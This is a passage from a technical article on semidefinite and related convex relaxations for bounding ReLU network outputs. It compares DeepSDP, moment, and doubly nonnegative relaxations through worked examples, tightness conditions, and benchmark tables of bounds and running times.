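| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

With one layer, the average DeepSDP bound is about 5% above the average maximum. With two layers it is 24% above, and the linear program's bound is nearly four times the maximum. For deeper networks we can only compare the bounds with one another. The linear program's bound is 1.6 times the DeepSDP bound at one layer and almost 14 times at five. The DeepSDP bound more than quadruples with each layer after the second, but the true maximum probably grows too, so it is unclear how much of the increase is looseness.

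Both semidefinite programs in this table use the exact description of ReLU, so the benchmark compares relaxations. It contains no run with the sector condition alone, so it does not measure how much the exact description improves a bound.

Few experiments isolate the effect of the description. Brown and colleagues removed constraints from a semidefinite verifier one group at a time, but they always kept the complementarity equality and the sign constraints, because published methods rarely omit them. In the closest test, Nishinaka and colleagues proved a loop with five ReLUs stable using products of sign constraints, but could not do so using static Zames–Falb constraints. The Zames–Falb constraints include every weighted sum of sector conditions on individual neurons, so the sector condition alone cannot prove stability either. This is a single example, and it concerns stability. For output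 bounds, the evidence is the small networks we solved by hand.

A loose bound may still be good enough. Fazlyab and colleagues also trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to control an unstable system with two state variables. The control input v has to stay between −1 and 1, and the first state variable follows

s₁⁺ = 1.2(s₁ + s₂) + v.

DeepSDP certifies that a state inside the square |s₁| ≤ 0.65, |s₂| ≤ 0.65 never leaves it, and this was the largest such square found. At the corner (a, a), even the strongest control v = −1 gives s₁⁺ = 2.4a − 1, which is larger than a whenever a exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.714. No controller could keep the state inside a square with a larger half-width than that, so the relaxation reduced the width by at most 9%.

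### When the relaxation is tight

A relaxation is tight if its bound equals the true maximum. The moment relaxation is tight when at least one optimal G has rank one. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita look for networks where such a G must exist.

They build on a method by Zhang that represents each variable as a vector and the constant 1 as a unit vector e. The entries of G are the inner products of these vectors. A vector's component along e can be read as the variable's mean, and the rest as its deviation from the mean. G has rank one exactly when all the vectors are parallel to e, meaning that every deviation is zero.

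We can use averages to derive their condition for a single neuron, that the midpoint of the input interval is at least zero. Let m be the midpoint and ρ half the width of the interval. The input constraint in the relaxation is then E[(X − m)²] ≤ ρ². Expanding the left-hand side gives

E[(X − m)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(X − Y)²] + 2E[Y(X − Y)] + 2m(E[Y] − E[X]).

The second term on the right is nonnegative because it is a mean square, and the third is nonnegative by the sector condition. If m ≥ 0, the fourth is also nonnegative, because y ≥ x. Therefore E[(Y − m)²] ≤ ρ², and the mean output cannot exceed m + ρ, the upper end of the interval. The neuron reaches this value, so the bound is exact. On the interval from −5 to 1, the midpoint m is −2, so the fourth term can be negative and the argument fails.

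For a rectangular input set, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita prove tightness for one hidden layer whose first weight matrix is the identity. Each input then feeds one neuron, so the problem splits into one problem per neuron. The printed theorem does not repeat the condition on the midpoints, but its proof depends on the single-neuron result, and the interval from −5 to 1 shows that some such condition is necessary.

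Requiring the identity matrix is a severe restriction, since hidden neurons in a trained network nearly always share inputs. Shared inputs alone can create a gap between the bound and the true maximum. In the earlier example with neuron inputs u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, the bound is 2.41ε and the true maximum is 2ε, even though both intervals are centred on zero.

The interval from −5 to 1 is also a counterexample to the theorem that the relaxation is always tight for one hidden layer and an ellipsoidal input set. The theorem fails in two dimensions even when the input set is a ball centred on zero.

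Let u lie in the unit disc, and take six neurons without biases whose weight vectors are the unit vectors at 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°. Let f be the sum of the six outputs. Two neurons with opposite weight vectors w and −w contribute |wᵀu| together, so

f(u) = |w₁ᵀu| + |w₂ᵀu| + |w₃ᵀu|

for the directions 0°, 60° and 120°. The maximum is 2, which the network reaches at u = (1, 0), where the terms are 1, ½ and ½.

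In the relaxation, let U be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, and for each neuron set

Y = (X + 1/√2)/2.

Every X has mean 0 and mean square ½, so E[Y²] and E[XY] are both ¼ and the equality holds on average. Each Y has mean 1/(2√2), so the sign constraints hold as well. The six means add up to 3/√2, so the relaxation's bound is at least about 2.12, more than the true maximum of 2. Adding the slope constraints on pairs of neurons does not change this, because any two outputs here differ by exactly half as much as their inputs.

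### Checking a bound after solving for it

Few networks meet the conditions that guarantee tightness in advance, so it is often more practical to solve the program and use the solution to check whether the bound is tight. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks with one hidden layer.

Their local Lipschitz constant is the largest distance between f(u) and f(u₀) over all inputs u within ε of a given input u₀. (The usual definition divides by the distance between the inputs.) If this constant is at most L for a classifier, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·L, so the label cannot change if √2·L is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores at u₀.

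To bound L² from above, they apply the S-procedure with nonnegative weights on all products of entries of the vector

(1, y − x, y),

along with a multiplier of either sign for each complementarity equality. This is the nonnegative version of the copositive multipliers from stability proofs, with a constant 1 added to the vector. Products with the 1 are the sign constraints themselves. They prove that this family contains both DeepSDP's multipliers and the static Zames–Falb multipliers, so its bound is never worse than the bound from either.

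The exactness check uses the dual program, whose variable H is a matrix of averaged products of the entries of (1, u, y). Suppose the optimal H has rank one. Its top left entry is 1, so H = hhᵀ for some h = (1, u*, y*), and the constraints on H apply to h. Let x* be the vector of neuron inputs at u*. The constraints on products with 1 give y* ≥ 0 and y* ≥ x*, and the equality constraint makes each entry of y* equal to 0 or to the matching entry of x*. So y* is what the network's neurons compute at u*. The input u* also lies within ε of u₀. If the two programs have the same optimal value, the output at u* is as far from f(u₀) as the upper bound allows, so the bound is exact and u* is a worst-case input.

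The rank-one test for unstable loops by Nishinaka and colleagues uses the same idea. They also construct a hierarchy of larger dual programs, which makes the test more likely to detect an unstable loop.

The bound can be exact even when the solution has higher rank. The network for |u| on the interval from −1 to 1 has a maximum of 1, reached at both ends. The relaxation gives exactly 1, but an equal mixture of the two ends is also an optimal solution, and it has rank two. Interior-point solvers tend to return such mixtures. The mean input of this mixture is u = 0, where the output is 0, so evaluating the network there doesn't show that the bound is exact. An ordinary search for bad inputs would quickly find u = 1, and any allowed input whose output equals the bound proves that the bound is exact.

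These programs become too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues first construct a smaller network that computes the same outputs near u₀. In a network with one hidden layer, neurons that stay off for every allowed input contribute nothing, and the combined contribution of those that stay on is linear in u. Only neurons that can switch need a ReLU, and there are fewer of these when ε is smaller.

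### An exact convex program

The bound in the first example was inexact because some constraints held on average but failed at individual points. Brown and colleagues show how to make them hold at every point.

The vector z contains y and y − x for every neuron, which are the positive and negative parts of x. It also contains the positive and negative parts of the network's inputs, a slack variable for each remaining inequality, and a constant 1. For example, x ≤ 1 becomes x + t = 1 with t ≥ 0.

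Equations are easy to enforce. Suppose a linear combination A of the variables should equal a. The program requires both

E[A] = a and E[A²] = a².

The variance of A is then zero, so A = a at every point in the average. This works in any semidefinite relaxation.

Inequalities are harder. A variable can have a positive mean and still be negative at some points, as y was at (−5, −3/2). To rule this out, Brown and colleagues require the matrix G to be completely positive, which means that it is an average of zzᵀ over vectors z with no negative entries. Now consider the condition that y(y − x) has mean zero. Neither factor is ever negative, so the product is never negative, and a mean of zero forces it to be zero at every point. Each point is then a genuine run of the network. The value of the program is an average of true outputs and cannot exceed the true maximum. (The proof also has to exclude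 directions in which z grows without limit, and a bounded input set does this.)

The resulting completely positive program is convex and exact, but it is intractable unless P = NP, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. All the difficulty comes from the complete positivity condition, since every other constraint is linear in G. The dual is also hard, and Ebihara and colleagues note that deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. The complete set of quadratic constraints for ReLU needs 2ⁿ copositivity conditions for n neurons, which is more than a million for n = 20.

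### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The converse holds for matrices up to 4 × 4 but fails for larger ones. If we require only these two properties, we get an ordinary semidefinite program, called the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

Each entry of G is the mean of a product, so requiring the entries to be nonnegative amounts to multiplying every pair of inequalities together. One of these products is y(1 − x) ≥ 0, so this relaxation gives the correct bound of 1 on the interval from −5 to 1.

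Including every product of two sign constraints does not close the gap in the disc example. There, y − x for one neuron equals y for the neuron with the opposite weight vector, so every product has the form yᵢyⱼ. If the two weight vectors are at an angle θ, the product has mean (1 + cos θ)/8, which is never negative. The same formula holds for the positive and negative parts of the inputs, so the bound stays at 2.12. Complete positivity would lower the bound to 2, because every point would then be a true run of the network, and f(u) never exceeds twice the length of u.

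Brown and colleagues tested the doubly nonnegative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. It usually gave the tightest bounds and was often exact. LayerSDP and DeepSDP were sometimes exact, and the 2018 moment relaxation never was. The older methods' median gaps were orders of magnitude larger, but such ratios can be misleading when the smaller gap is close to zero.

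The comparison also understates how well the 2018 relaxation performs if the experiment used the version printed in the paper. To place the older methods in a common framework, the paper rewrites them with y and y − x as separate variables, and it describes the rewritten 2018 program as equivalent to the original. The printed program is looser, because the equation that ties a neuron's input to the previous layer has to hold only on average. For example, suppose u is fixed at −1, the neuron's input is u, and the pair (y, y − x) is (1, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability. The means are ½ and 1½, whose difference is −1 as required, and the product y(y − x) is always zero. The rewritten program therefore allows a mean output of ½, whereas the original allows only 0.

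In their ablation test, removing the requirement of nonnegative entries produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000. That requirement supplies both the products between neurons and the quadratic form of the input box, which is the product of the slacks u − l and h − u, so the errors cannot all be attributed to losing the products between neurons. Without the quadratic form of the box, nothing limits the mean square of the inputs. For most networks the program should then have no finite optimum, so the reported errors probably depend on where the solver stopped.

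### Hierarchies between the two

Parrilo constructed a sequence of semidefinite programs that starts at the doubly nonnegative relaxation and approaches the completely positive program. It is easiest to describe on the certificate side. Replacing each nonnegative variable by a square tᵢ², we can prove that a matrix Q is copositive by showing that

(Σ tᵢ²)ʳ · Σ Qᵢⱼtᵢ²tⱼ²

is a sum of squares of polynomials. For r = 0 this succeeds exactly when Q is a positive semidefinite matrix plus a matrix with no negative entries, the same approximation that the copositive stability tests use. Larger values of r cover more copositive matrices, and every strictly copositive matrix passes for some r.

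Each level is still a semidefinite program, but the number of monomials in t grows quickly with r. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels scale poorly, and they did not test them. They suggest faster versions, due to Ahmadi and Majumdar, that replace the sum-of-squares condition with stronger conditions that a linear or second-order cone program can check. These versions are somewhat less tight at each level.

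It is also hard to tell in advance which level of the hierarchy a particular network needs. Branch and bound is similarly unpredictable, since the number of cases can grow exponentially, but each case is easier to solve because more neurons are fixed on or off.

### Computing time and scale

The table gives the average running time per network, in seconds, for each level of accuracy in the 2019 benchmark. The benchmark ran on a personal computer with 8 GB of memory. The linear program's time was negligible.

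| Hidden layers | Integer programming | DeepSDP | Moment relaxation (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 25.96 | 8.26 | 4.71 |
| 3 | – | 34.18 | 31.20 |
| 4 | – | 78.95 | 94.74 |
| 5 | – | 164.63 | 207.77 |

With one hidden layer, integer programming was exact and about 20 times faster than DeepSDP, so there was no reason to use a relaxation. Adding a second layer increased the running time of integer programming by a factor of about 650, compared with 10 for DeepSDP. Exact solvers have improved since then, so the crossover point in this table is out of date.

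The main obstacle for semidefinite programs is the size of the matrix G. For 65,000 neurons, G has about 2.1 billion distinct entries, which take up roughly 17 GB at eight bytes each before the solver starts. The doubly nonnegative relaxation uses two variables for each neuron where DeepSDP uses one, which roughly quadruples the number of entries, and it adds an inequality for each entry.

Exploiting sparsity or using the eigenvalue form of the dual lowers this cost, but neither removes the gap in the relaxation itself.

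SDP-CROWN, which handles models of about this size, instead uses semidefinite relaxations only to tighten linear bounds. The disc example shows how much tighter bounds can get. Each of the six neuron inputs ranges from −1 to 1, so the chord gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 for each neuron, and the six chords add up to a bound of 3. The semidefinite relaxation also uses the constraint u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1 and gives a bound of 2.12, which is much closer to the true maximum of 2.
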